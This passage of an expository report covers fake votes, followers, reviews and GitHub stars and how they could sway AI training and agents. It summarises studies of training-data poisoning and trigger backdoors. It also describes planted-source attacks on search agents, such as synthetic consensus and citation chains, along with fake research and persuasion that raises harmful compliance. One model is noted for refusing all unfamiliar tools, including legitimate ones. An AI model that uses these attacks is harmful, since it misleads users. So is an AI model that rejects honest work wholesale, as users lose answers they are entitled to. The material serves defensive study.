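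The dataset's documentation warns that public scores influence later voters, citing Muchnik and colleagues' experiment with planted votes. If real users responded the same way here, they would add their own votes to those the attacker had bought. But Glenski and Weninger found no such effect on Reddit comments, so the attacker might have to buy every vote.

Most of the data has little to do with norms. Cooking, baking and engineering supply about 42% of the pairs, and the researchers looked for communities where answers had some objective basis. The main exception, with 11% of the pairs, is a forum where people try to change one another's views. Bought votes on the cooking forums would mostly promote bad recipes, but on this forum they could affect which arguments a model learns to prefer.

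### Popular explanations as a pattern for good writing

A small number of popular posts can also help select training text from the rest of the web. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a large comparison of ways to select training text, trained a simple classifier to distinguish examples of good text from random web pages, using about 400,000 documents split evenly between the two. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and responses, and from high-scoring posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers then kept the 10% of web pages that most resembled the good examples.

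Under this rule, a bought vote could put an answer among about 200,000 good examples. A single answer would have almost no effect. But if an attacker got thousands of sneering explanations to the top of the forum, the classifier might score sneering pages across the web slightly higher, including pages the attacker had never seen.

The classifier probably isn't sensitive enough for this. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that a classifier trained on the same kinds of examples gave many well-written, informative pages a zero probability of being high quality. It may have learned to give low scores to news articles because they aren't written as questions and answers. A filter that responds mainly to format would pass on little of what a text recommends, though it might still pass on a tone.

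*DataComp-LM* also gives developers a reason to be wary of popularity even when nobody fakes it. Training on the pages the classifier selected led to an average score of 41.0 on 22 tests of knowledge, language and reasoning. When the researchers instead used OpenWebText2 pages, which Reddit votes had originally selected, as the good examples, the score was 34.7, lower than with Wikipedia. In a separate comparison, smaller models trained on pages selected by PageRank, a measure of how many well-linked pages link to a page, scored 26.1, compared with 27.5 for models trained without that extra filter. None of the 22 tests measured norms, so these results don't show which filter would teach a model better norms.

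Developers were still using the explanation forum in 2025. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines the *DataComp-LM* classifier with one of its own, trained partly on text that a language model had rated for educational value. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) tried the forum's explanations as good examples and compared them with the highest-scoring part of its own data. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) still describes the filter and its use of karma to pick answers.

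Other developers ask a language model to judge quality. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish language model, used another model to score about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5, then used the scores to train faster classifiers. Buying votes would be useless against this method, so an attacker would have to write text that the scoring model rated highly. These projects all publish their methods, and large commercial laboratories may choose their data differently.

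### How much planted text it takes

Paying to get a text into a training set is worthwhile only if a small amount of text can change a model. A joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that it can, at least for a very narrow effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to try to make a model produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase.

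The attack worked with 250 planted documents at every model size and failed with 100. Those 250 documents were enough even for the largest models, which trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and where the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. Researchers had expected larger models to need more planted text because they train on more clean text. The number of planted documents also mattered much more than their share when the study's researchers fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

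Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the effect lasts through realistic safety training, so their study doesn't show that it would survive in a finished product. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic cautions in its summary that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the data, not producing enough of it. A vote threshold adds to that difficulty, though WebText's would have added little.

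### Why a trigger is easier to plant than a norm

A strange trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in ordinary writing, so the model learns nearly everything about it from the planted documents, and adding more clean text doesn't contradict them. But how to treat a beginner comes up in forum threads, novels, teaching manuals and advice columns. An essay in favour of mockery competes with all of these for influence on the model, and a larger dataset contains more of them.

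Another difference is that a trigger only has to produce one fixed response to one cue, while a norm has to influence behaviour without a cue, in situations that the planted text never mentioned. These differences are reasons to doubt that 250 documents would change a model's norms, but they aren't evidence that 250 couldn't, because Souly and colleagues tested only triggers.

Experiments on factual beliefs suggest that dislodging a familiar idea takes more planted text. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), researchers further trained existing models on text that contained false statements. One model changed its answer to a question from "puck", which was correct, to "ball". When at least 90% of the relevant text was false, models of every size gave the false answer more than 55% of the time, and they gave it less often when the share was smaller. An attacker who buys a few votes will rarely control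 90% of what a model learns about any topic, especially politeness.

Preferences may be easier to shift than facts. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted short passages that favoured one company over a rival, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. The passages made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the training text. Models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters became more likely to favour the promoted company, even without a trigger.

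Much of this shift faded when the researchers fine-tuned the models to follow instructions. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. If the trend continued, much larger models would keep very little, but we can't tell from models this small whether it would. A preference for one aircraft maker is also closer to esteem for a name than to a norm, though an attacker might want that esteem as a first step towards making someone an exemplar.

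The same study suggests that an attacker may not need fake popularity. Graf and colleagues estimated that about 0.13% of web pages would accept a planted comment and then carry it through the filters of Dolma 3, a recent open training set. That is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the dataset. The filters score whole pages, so a comment that no reader liked can get in because someone else's article above it is good. The estimate comes from a simulation, since the researchers didn't post anything on real sites.

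Two other experiments that Souly and colleagues cite more closely resemble vote tampering. Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a trigger by corrupting the human comparisons used to train a preference model. Forum votes can supply this kind of data. Wan and colleagues (2023) found that as few as 100 planted examples during fine-tuning could make a model treat chosen words or phrases as negative. An attacker might use a similar method to damage an honest person's reputation. But in both experiments the researchers altered the content of the training data directly, while someone who buys votes can only alter how a developer selects or labels examples.

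### Machines that watch a demonstrator

Some machines learn by watching another agent act, which is closer to how the newcomer learns from the forum's star. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes agents that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained to navigate simulated worlds by following an expert. The agents could still repeat a route long after the expert had left. According to *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), they could also learn from a single human demonstration, even though they had never trained on human data.

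The researchers put an expert in the training environment and built in a bias that directed these agents' attention towards it, so the agents didn't have to work out whom to follow. The researchers found that both the expert and the bias were among the ingredients needed for this kind of learning to emerge. The main results therefore show that a machine can learn quickly from a good guide, but not that it can tell a good guide from a bad one. If its designers used popularity to decide which agent deserved that attention, an attacker could buy popularity and take the expert's place.

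The agents were also learning routes, which are easier to check than norms because an agent that follows a useless guide earns no reward. For a machine to detect a guide with bad norms in the same way, its designers would have to reward good norms, which would require a way to recognise them.

### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have used faked votes or followers to change the norms that a trained model expresses. The closest work on faked votes concerns leaderboards, which rank models by having people vote between two models' answers. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) simulated an attacker who submits questions only in the language in which his favoured model does best. The study added up to 10,000 such votes, about a tenth of the total, to data from the website LMArena. It points out that if developers reuse the questions to test new models, the results will also favour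 models similar to the attacker's. Such an attack could influence which model people choose, but it doesn't change what any model has learned.

Researchers could test this directly without deceiving anyone. They could take a set of forum answers with their real scores, make a copy with fake votes added to the contemptuous answers, and apply one of the published rules to both versions. They could then train the same model on each and compare how the two respond to beginners' questions. Running the test with different numbers of fake votes would show how many an attacker needs, and repeating it after ordinary safety training would show whether the effect lasts. The Stanford dataset would be convenient to start with because it includes the score of every comment.

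## Experiments on AI agents shown fake endorsements

A language model can also encounter fake signs of esteem after training. AI agents are programs in which a language model searches, buys or takes other actions for a user. People now ask them to read the web and recommend what to do, and an attacker who puts false praise where an agent will read it may change the recommendation. Researchers can test this more easily on models than on people because they can repeat the same choice thousands of times and change only one sentence.

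Nearly all of these tests are about products or services. A few are about moral judgements, but they vary how many others hold a view or who holds it, not how admired the holder is.

### What a popularity claim is worth

It is hard to measure a popularity claim's effect by adding it to one of two otherwise identical products and counting how often a model picks that one, because many claims get the product picked almost every time. When prices were equal, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked headphones described as a best-seller in all 144 trials, but it also picked headphones with an added neutral fact nearly every time.

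Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, avoided this problem by raising the price of the praised product until the model chose it only half the time. They call that premium the claim's price-equivalent. Suppose a model picks the praised headphones 60% of the time when they cost 12% more than the others, and 30% of the time when they cost 18% more. A straight line between those two points crosses 50% at a premium of 14%, so the claim is worth 14% of the price.

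The researchers used six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, and tested each pair at eight premiums from 0 to 26%. Models tend to choose whichever product comes first, so the praised product came first in exactly half of the trials. These are the results for headphones, as a percentage of the price:

| Model | "A popular choice" | Over 1,000 customers | Best-selling, over 10,000 customers | #1 best-selling, over 100,000 customers | Recommended by experts | Neutral sentence |
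|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 1.3 | 12.9 | 21.4 | 19.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.0 | 0.4 | 10.4 | 14.0 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 0 | 13.4 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.0 | 1.0 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Jev | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 15.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

(Jev is a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text.)

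For GPT-4o, the claim of 10,000 customers was worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones, while the claim of 1,000 customers was worth less than a neutral sentence. The meaning of the claim seems to matter more than the extra words, because the 10,000-customer claim was still worth 10.6% when the rival product had a neutral sentence of the same length. But the stronger claims also used stronger wording, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the number of customers. A dishonest seller would have good reason to claim the larger number, since doing so takes no more effort.

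Expert endorsements worked only when the expertise matched the product. GPT-4o valued a recommendation for a coffee machine at 1.9% when it came from audio experts and 21.6% when it came from relevant experts. The children in Chudek and colleagues' study were similarly selective. If models treated norms the same way, making someone famous for photography would do little to help an attacker spread a norm about how to treat beginners.

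Claude Sonnet looks the most resistant of the language models, but a price-equivalent depends on how sensitive a model is to price as well as on how much the claim sways it. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet still preferred the headphones that experts had recommended, but it stopped choosing them as soon as they cost slightly more. The table omits Amazon's Nova Micro because that model was so insensitive to price. It chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the prices differed by 10%, and it kept choosing best-sellers at more than double the price.

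The percentages are also rough. The test used only six pairs of headphones, and GPT-4o's results for the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10% on one pair to over 26% on another. Rephrasing the task changed the results for the strong claims by up to about eight percentage points.

Preferring the best-seller can be reasonable. Buecheler and colleagues treated every claim as true, and a product that 10,000 people have bought may well be better than one that nobody has mentioned. The models are vulnerable because they gave the claim considerable weight even though they had no way to check it, much as a newcomer does with a follower count.

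### When an agent has something else to compare

Fake esteem may matter less when an agent has better information. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market built by Microsoft. Agents acting for customers look for a restaurant or a contractor, exchange messages with agents acting for businesses, and pay one business. Each customer needs particular items and amenities at the lowest price. The researchers added either invented awards and certifications or invented reviews and customer counts to a business's description, then compared its earnings with those under an honest description.

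Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by false awards or false popularity. GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were nearly as resistant. GPT-4o was more vulnerable, as were two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, which paid more to businesses with either.

The products in Buecheler and colleagues' test differed only in price and the added sentence, whereas the market's agents could ask whether a restaurant served the right dish. The quiz players in Brand and colleagues' experiment also preferred actual scores to popularity when they could see both. An agent that has to work out how people ought to behave may have little besides endorsements to judge by, so its position would be closer to the headphone shopper's.

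A dishonest business in this market could also gain more by answering quickly than by inventing awards or customers, because agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third.

### Sources that agree and sources that cite one another

An agent that searches the web can compare several sources, but this helps only if the sources are independent. Suppose one product in ten is good, and honest reviewers recommend good products 60% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. Three independent recommendations raise the chance that a product is good from 10% to 75%. If the second and third reviewers copied the first, the chance rises only to 25%. If the seller wrote all three reviews, it stays at 10%.

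In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how 13 models handle planted sources. They wrote 44 questions asking for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology, then replaced some of the search results with pages that promoted a particular brand. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's final answer recommended that brand. For comparison, every model also answered the questions with unaltered results.

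In an attack the researchers call synthetic consensus, three planted pages recommend the product without mentioning one another. They appear to come from different places, such as an institution, a news outlet and a forum. In a citation chain, a page posing as an authority recommends the product, a review cites that page, and a forum post cites both. A careful reader could see that the chain rests on a single source, but the pages in a synthetic consensus show no sign of their common origin.

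| Model | One forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 9% | 2% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23% | 34% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25% | 46% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 73% | 66% |
| Average of all 13 models | 14% | 25% | 37% |

The citation chain succeeded more often on average, although its flaw is easier to see. Chen and colleagues suggest that most models recommend an unfamiliar brand only when given both an authority and agreement. The chain supplies both, so the experiment doesn't show whether the citations themselves made it more persuasive.

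Newer models weren't consistently safer. Gemini 3.5 Flash resisted synthetic consensus much better than the older Gemini 3 Flash, but the citation chain misled it more often. Models from different companies differed more than these two versions did.

On Gemini 3 Flash, synthetic consensus succeeded 39% of the time with one planted page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Showing several copies of the same forged authority made almost no difference, and neither did moving the planted pages down the list of results. An attacker therefore needs what look like several different sources, which Sybil identities provide.

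Hidden instructions on a page to recommend the brand succeeded only 0.3% of the time on average. Developers have trained models to ignore commands in web pages, but a page with false evidence contains no commands to ignore, and the agent draws the conclusion itself.

These percentages are for cases where the attacker's pages already appear in the search results, and they include only outright recommendations. Of the citation chains that failed, 15% still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim.

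### Defences that helped, and what they cost

Chen and colleagues tried two defences on three of the more vulnerable models. The first was a prompt that told the agent to examine and cross-check its sources and watch for signs of manipulation. It reduced the overall attack success rate from 31% to 25% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20% to 13% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17% to 6% on MiniMax-M2.7.

The second was to run the same models inside OpenClaw, a widely available program for building agents, with its ordinary settings. The success rate fell to 13% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 14% on MiniMax-M2.7 but rose to 34% on Gemini 3 Flash, where attacks with a single forged authority succeeded 32 percentage points more often than before. The researchers don't know which part of OpenClaw caused this, so developers can't assume a safeguard that works on one model will work on another.

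They recommend that agents track where each claim came from and check whether sources are independent, but they didn't test this. These checks might expose a citation chain but would be harder to use against a synthetic consensus, because the agent would have to discover that one party controls pages that look unrelated. The same problem defeats symmetric reputation scores.

The models that resisted best did so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched little, and the researchers think it relied mostly on what it had learned in training.

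A further test showed the limits of both approaches. The researchers asked the models to recommend add-ons that let an agent do jobs such as booking travel or running a payroll, and planted three sources that agreed on an add-on that doesn't exist. Relying on training is little help here, because the training never covered the invented add-on. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten cases and gave the command to install it. The newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16 of 18 in a similar test.

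Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the invented add-ons. But when the search results were genuine, it gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its real add-ons. Refusing everything unfamiliar stops an attacker, but it also excludes honest newcomers, who have no reputation yet either.

### Whether models notice the fakes

A model might resist fake praise if it could recognise it, but in 2025 neither people nor models could do so reliably from the text of a review. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 British adults 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model. Participants judged 50.8% of the reviews correctly, about the same as guessing, and identified 36% of the fakes.

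Seven leading models from early 2025 judged the same reviews, and none scored above 50%. Together they caught about 9% of the fakes. Grok-3 called every review real, and o1 caught almost none of the fakes it had written. People were suspicious of glowing reviews, while models tended to trust long ones. A dishonest seller could account for both tendencies by writing a long, mildly critical review.

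The study used only 50 reviews, all from one product category, and newer models may do better. It also tested whether a machine had written the text, not whether the praise was sincere. A seller can pay a person to write a false review, and analyzing its style would not reveal the payment.

More recent models often recognise a fake when asked about it. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) invented ingredients, workplace practices and rental terms, then wrote text resembling academic abstracts that linked them to serious harm. They had eight models rank seven products, jobs or homes, one of which truthfully claimed to be free of the invented thing. An agent that believed the research would rank that item higher.

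When the researchers asked directly, seven of the eight models identified the academic text as fake in 98% to 100% of trials. The eighth, Grok 4.1 Fast, did so in 80%. But models rarely raised the problem while ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most often, but when the text arrived as a search result, it identified the manipulation in only 6% to 10% of its explanations. In at least one case, it called the text fabricated but still promoted the item.

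When a simulated search result included the false research, the models ranked the item in the top two in an average of 56% of beauty product rankings, compared with 39% when the result made the same claim without the research. The models differed widely. The Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable in most categories, while the GPT-5.4 models ranked the item no higher than usual. Asking for more reasoning generally made little difference.

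More capable models were more exposed in one respect, because they were more likely than cheaper models to look up the unfamiliar term and find the false research. Telling models to distrust unfamiliar terms wouldn't solve this. The models could distinguish the inventions from well-known things almost perfectly, but they were much worse at distinguishing them from real things that had first appeared in 2026. Given an invention and a real thing from 2026, they would have rated the real one more credible only 56% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

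Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 did very well against false praise in the simulated market and the web searches, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did poorly against false research here. The difference may lie in the models, since 27% of the synthetic consensus attacks in Chen and colleagues' study also succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5. Another possible explanation is that a cautious model tends to doubt praise but act on warnings. If so, an attacker might get a model to favour one person's conduct by inventing evidence against everyone else's. None of the studies compared praise and warnings directly.

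The models' task here was to rank products, and most of them did so without judging whether the text they were shown was genuine. A developer who tested a model only by asking it whether a text was genuine would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

### Moral views and who holds them

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested moral judgements, which are closer to norms than a choice of headphones is. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether someone may break a promise to prevent serious harm. Each model answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then showed it a different view and measured how far its answer moved.

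In the first of three studies, each model read an argument for a view at a chosen distance from its own. Arguments for views one or two points away closed 30% to 50% of the gap, while those for views at least four points away closed 7% to 24%. Most of the newer models stayed receptive over a wider range than the older ones. An attacker might therefore do better to move a model in small steps, though the study didn't test repeated steps. The pattern didn't carry over to a small set of factual questions, where one model, Qwen-3.7-Max, never moved towards the wrong answer.

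In the second study, the researchers kept the view the same but told the model that it came from a previous answer by the model itself, the user or another AI. Models were generally most influenced by views they took to be their own. This is like misreporting what a trusted figure approves of, except that the trusted figure was the model's past self. An attacker who could alter an agent's record of its earlier answers might not need an admired person.

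The third study comes closest to testing coordinated amplification of a norm. A model gave its view, then read arguments from three copies of itself, each defending a position the researchers had assigned. The more capable models kept their view when two copies argued against it and one argued for it, but changed it when all three argued against it. One of these models became more confident in its original view when a single copy argued for it.

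The agreement was artificial, like a crowd of purchased followers, but it still changed the models' moral judgements. Each agent also gave an argument, so the models may have responded to the arguments rather than the number of agents. If the effect depends on unanimity, one honest dissenter could undo much of it. An attacker could silence dissent more easily in a private exchange among a few agents than on a busy forum.

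Moral verdicts can also shift for reasons unrelated to esteem. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed their verdict on who was at fault in a conflict 27% of the time when researchers retold the story in the third person. Appeals to what other people thought made models more hesitant when the story pushed them to blame its narrator. A test of prestige would therefore need control stories with equally large changes of wording, or researchers might mistake this instability for an effect of prestige.

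None of these studies attributes the same moral view to people of differing prestige, and no published experiment appears to have done so. Work on status suggests conflicting predictions about what such an experiment would find. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), describing one partner's credentials and expertise produced a 6% asymmetry between partners, which could easily have been chance. Stating outright whose judgement took precedence produced a 35% asymmetry. The paper concludes that models respond mainly to instructions about whom to heed, and much less to the social cues people use to infer status.

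That result came from a pilot study, which may have been too small to detect a modest effect. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) cites research that found the opposite. In that research, models gave more weight to sources with higher apparent standing, even without being told how to rank them. The paper also cites evidence that models favour the interests of high-status people in moral dilemmas, but this doesn't show that models adopt those people's standards.

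The best evidence that false standing can affect a model's conduct comes from a study that Buecheler and colleagues describe. The researchers tested safety compliance in 126,000 conversations with three leading models, using seven classic persuasion techniques. The techniques raised the rate of at least partial compliance from 35% to 51%. Appeals to authority and to what others do each had a significant effect. The models departed from a standard they usually followed, which is closer to breaking a norm than to learning one.

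Buecheler and colleagues' pricing method could measure the influence of prestige on norms more directly. A researcher could describe two approaches to answering beginners, attribute one to a forum member with forty thousand followers and the other to a member with forty, and ask a model which to recommend. She would then make the popular member's approach increasingly harmful to beginners until the model recommended it only half the time. That point would show how much harm forty thousand followers can outweigh. Swapping the two members would test whether their follower counts had affected the model's recommendations.

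### Steering a choice and teaching a norm

The forum newcomer who learned a norm from a popular member went on mocking beginners for months, on threads that member had never seen. Even if a popular member's example changed a model's recommendation, the model wouldn't have learned a norm in this way, because its parameters don't change during a conversation. An agent that recommends falsely praised headphones today starts tomorrow's session as it was before, unless its developer has given it a memory.

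To test whether a model had adopted a norm, researchers would remove the admired person and observe how the model behaved in a situation he had never discussed. Wang and Koch partly did this by planting a view, giving the model a counterargument, and measuring how much of the view survived. But they restated the planted view each time, so it was still in the model's context when it answered.

Most of the experiments therefore test only the first of the learner's three steps, choosing whom to trust. A model could constantly fail at that step without ever adopting a lasting standard. A model that ignores fake awards while shopping may also have already learned bad norms from its training data.

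The effects of steering can still outlast a session. The planted pages stay on the web, so an agent may find them again each time someone asks the same question. An agent with a memory may also carry a false endorsement into later tasks. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study, *AgentPoison*, that attacked agents by corrupting their long-term memory. A developer who trained the next model on records of such sessions could make the change permanent.

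An agent can also pass a norm on to a person without adopting it. The newcomer might ask her assistant how experienced members treat beginners on the astronomy forum. If the assistant found three planted pages that agreed, it might tell her that good members are blunt and that beginners expect it. She might then start mocking beginners, even though the assistant itself had not changed. Chen and colleagues think this kind of manipulation plausibly extends to questions with no checkable answer, though they tested only recommendations.

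## The trade in fake followers, reviews, stars and citations, and cases that reached AI systems

In the laboratory, researchers gave AI agents false endorsements by inserting them into search results. Outside it, an attacker has to make fake signs of prestige or buy them, and sellers have offered them openly for well over a decade. Journalists, academics and a NATO research centre have placed test orders, so the prices are known. The size of the trade is harder to establish because undetected fakes are counted as real.

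### Followers at a penny each

Nicholas Confessore and colleagues at the New York Times investigated Devumi, an American company that sold followers on Twitter and other sites, for *The Follower Factory* (2018). They opened a test account and paid $225 for 25,000 followers. Roughly the first 10,000 looked like real people, with photographs, full names and home towns. The rest had no pictures, and their names were jumbles of letters and numbers. At that price, the star of the astronomy forum would have paid $360 for his 40,000 followers, and the 500 that Munger gave some of his accounts would have cost less than $5.

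Fake followers are cheap because sellers use the same accounts for many customers. The reporters estimated that Devumi had at least 3.5 million automated accounts and had supplied more than 200 million followers, so the average account followed more than fifty customers. At least 55,000 of the accounts used the names, photographs or other details of real Twitter users.

The reporters could spot purchased followers by plotting the date each follower joined Twitter against the order in which they followed the account. Real followers joined Twitter at many different times, so their points scatter across the chart. A purchased batch tends to form a visible band because the seller created many of the accounts together. A careful seller could probably avoid this by mixing old and new accounts and delivering them slowly, but that would be too much work for a penny per follower.

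In October 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled its first case over the sale of fake social media influence. Its complaint alleged that a company called Devumi had filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers from customers including actors, athletes and law firm partners. The settlement banned Devumi's owner, German Calas, from selling fake social media influence again. It also imposed a $2.5 million judgment, of which he had to pay only $250,000. Devumi had already closed, and the FTC took no action against its customers.

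### What a false account costs

An attacker who wants to vote on posts, or to pose as grateful beginners, needs accounts he controls. Many platforms try to limit such accounts by texting a code to a phone number, and sellers get around this check by renting out numbers for a single text message. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tracked the price of this service on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, verifying one account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia.

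Two accounts could have cast all 60 votes that got essays on mocking beginners into a training set. At the British price, the attacker would have paid 20 cents to verify both accounts. A site may ignore votes from new accounts, so the attacker might also have to spend some weeks giving them a plausible history.

The Cambridge researchers also found that account prices rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the month before national elections. Both services can show a user's phone number to other people, so anyone who wants to pass for a local voter needs a local number. The rise suggests that some buyers have political aims. Such buyers resemble someone who wants to spread a norm more closely than a company selling headphones does. But the prices don't show what the buyers did with their accounts or whether they persuaded anybody.

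NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia has tested how long purchased social media engagement lasts. For *Falling Behind* (2019), Sebastian Bay and Rolf Fredheim spent €300 on 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers across Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. About four-fifths were still in place four weeks later. The researchers also reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms, and 95% of the sample were still active three weeks later.

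The centre has repeated the test several times. In 2020 the same €300 bought about 338,000 items, though nearly all were video views, which are the cheapest to fake. The platforms have changed a good deal since then, so these tests are better evidence of how the trade worked than of how long purchased items would stay up today.

### Reviews that sellers pay for

A fake review costs more than a fake follower because somebody has to buy the product. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied the trade on Amazon in *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022). Because purchased reviews are hard to recognise from their wording, they watched the private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. A seller posts a picture of the product. A member of the group buys it on Amazon at full price and leaves a five-star review, and the seller then refunds the money, sometimes with a few dollars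 extra. Amazon can label the review a verified purchase because the reviewer paid for the product on its site.

The researchers followed about 1,500 products they had found in these groups. While a seller was recruiting, the product's average rating and number of reviews rose. After the seller stopped, the rating fell and one-star reviews became more common, especially for new products. The researchers concluded that the sellers were mostly promoting poor products rather than helping good but unknown ones get started. They also used a brief period when Amazon deleted many more reviews than usual to show that the manipulation itself had increased sales.

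Amazon deleted many of the purchased reviews, but it took more than 100 days on average, and by then the seller had already made his sales. Disappointed customers also partly corrected the ratings by posting one-star reviews. The astronomy forum lacks this correction, because beginners who leave after its star member mocks them have nowhere to post a review.

*Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure* (2022), a second study by the same three researchers and two others, describes a way to identify sellers who buy fake reviews without reading any reviews. The people in the Facebook groups each review many of the products advertised there, so those products share far more reviewers than ordinary products do. This pattern is harder for a seller to avoid than badly written reviews, because he would have to find reviewers who have never worked for his competitors. Devumi's accounts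 showed a similar pattern, since each followed dozens of people who had nothing else in common.

### Stars, downloads and false histories on GitHub

GitHub is the main website where programmers publish software. Each project has its own page and files, called a repository, and users can star a repository to bookmark it or show that they like it. He, Yang and colleagues (a different He), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, describe the star count as the site's most widely used popularity signal. Developers use it to choose software, so a false count can lead them to install something dangerous.

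In 2023, Fraser Marlow and colleagues at the software company behind Dagster bought GitHub stars from two shops for *Tracking the Fake GitHub Star Black Market*. One shop advertised 1,000 stars for as little as $64, while the other charged €0.85 per star. A month later, about a quarter of the cheaper stars had disappeared, but all of the more expensive ones remained.

He and colleagues built a program to find fake stars across GitHub. It looks for accounts that star a repository and do almost nothing else, and for large groups of accounts that star the same repositories at about the same time. The program flagged about six million stars on more than 18,000 repositories between 2019 and 2024, with most of the growth in 2024. In July of that year, about one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars appeared to have received fake stars.

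The researchers call these stars suspected fakes, because the pattern doesn't prove that anyone sold them. A teacher who told a class of newcomers to star her project could produce a similar pattern. The program would also miss accounts that a seller ran carefully enough to look independent. But by early 2025 GitHub had removed about 90% of the flagged repositories, which suggests that most of the suspicions were right. It had removed only a little over half of the flagged accounts, so many of the others could presumably still star other projects.

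The total is also surprisingly cheap. At the lower price that Marlow and colleagues found, six million stars would have cost less than $400,000.

Most of the stars promoted malicious software that posed as pirated programs, game cheats or tools for trading cryptocurrency. These repositories lasted only a short time, which was all they needed. Some honest projects may also have bought stars to get noticed, but the stars attracted real users for less than two months and then became a burden. Early popularity didn't sustain itself as it did in Nakata and colleagues' simulation, perhaps because programmers can try the software and find that it isn't much good.

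Attackers often fake several signs of prestige at once. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals abused GitHub, YouTube and VirusTotal to push crypto-stealing malware* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Check Point uncovered. The campaign's programs claimed to predict the results of online gambling games or find profitable trades, but they redirected users' cryptocurrency payments to the attacker. The attacker ran at least six GitHub accounts, some of which appeared as contributors to one another's projects. On SourceForge, another software-sharing site, the programs had coordinated positive reviews and more than 44,000 recorded downloads. On VirusTotal, where people check whether files are dangerous, some of the samples had favourable votes and comments calling them safe.

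About 37,460 of the 44,000 downloads seemed to come from Android phones and tablets, although the software ran only on Windows and Mac. Check Point suggests that the attacker may have used Android devices to inflate the number. Someone who saw only the total would have had no reason to doubt it, so SourceForge could have caught this much more easily than its visitors.

Other attackers copy a real project's history instead of faking an audience. In *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware*, a developer writing as Orchid (2026) describes searching for his own project on Bing and finding somebody else's copy of it. The copy had the same name, description and record of past changes, and listed him as a contributor. The only difference was a new link to a file that he later recognised as part of a malware campaign. Every few hours, the attackers deleted their last change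 and made it again, presumably to keep the copy looking recently updated.

On GitHub, anyone can copy the whole record of another developer's work in a moment. An attacker can use the copy to pass for a serious developer without the effort that a long record of careful work usually takes. Orchid reported two repositories with copied records to GitHub, which took about six weeks to remove them.

### Citations as scholarly authority

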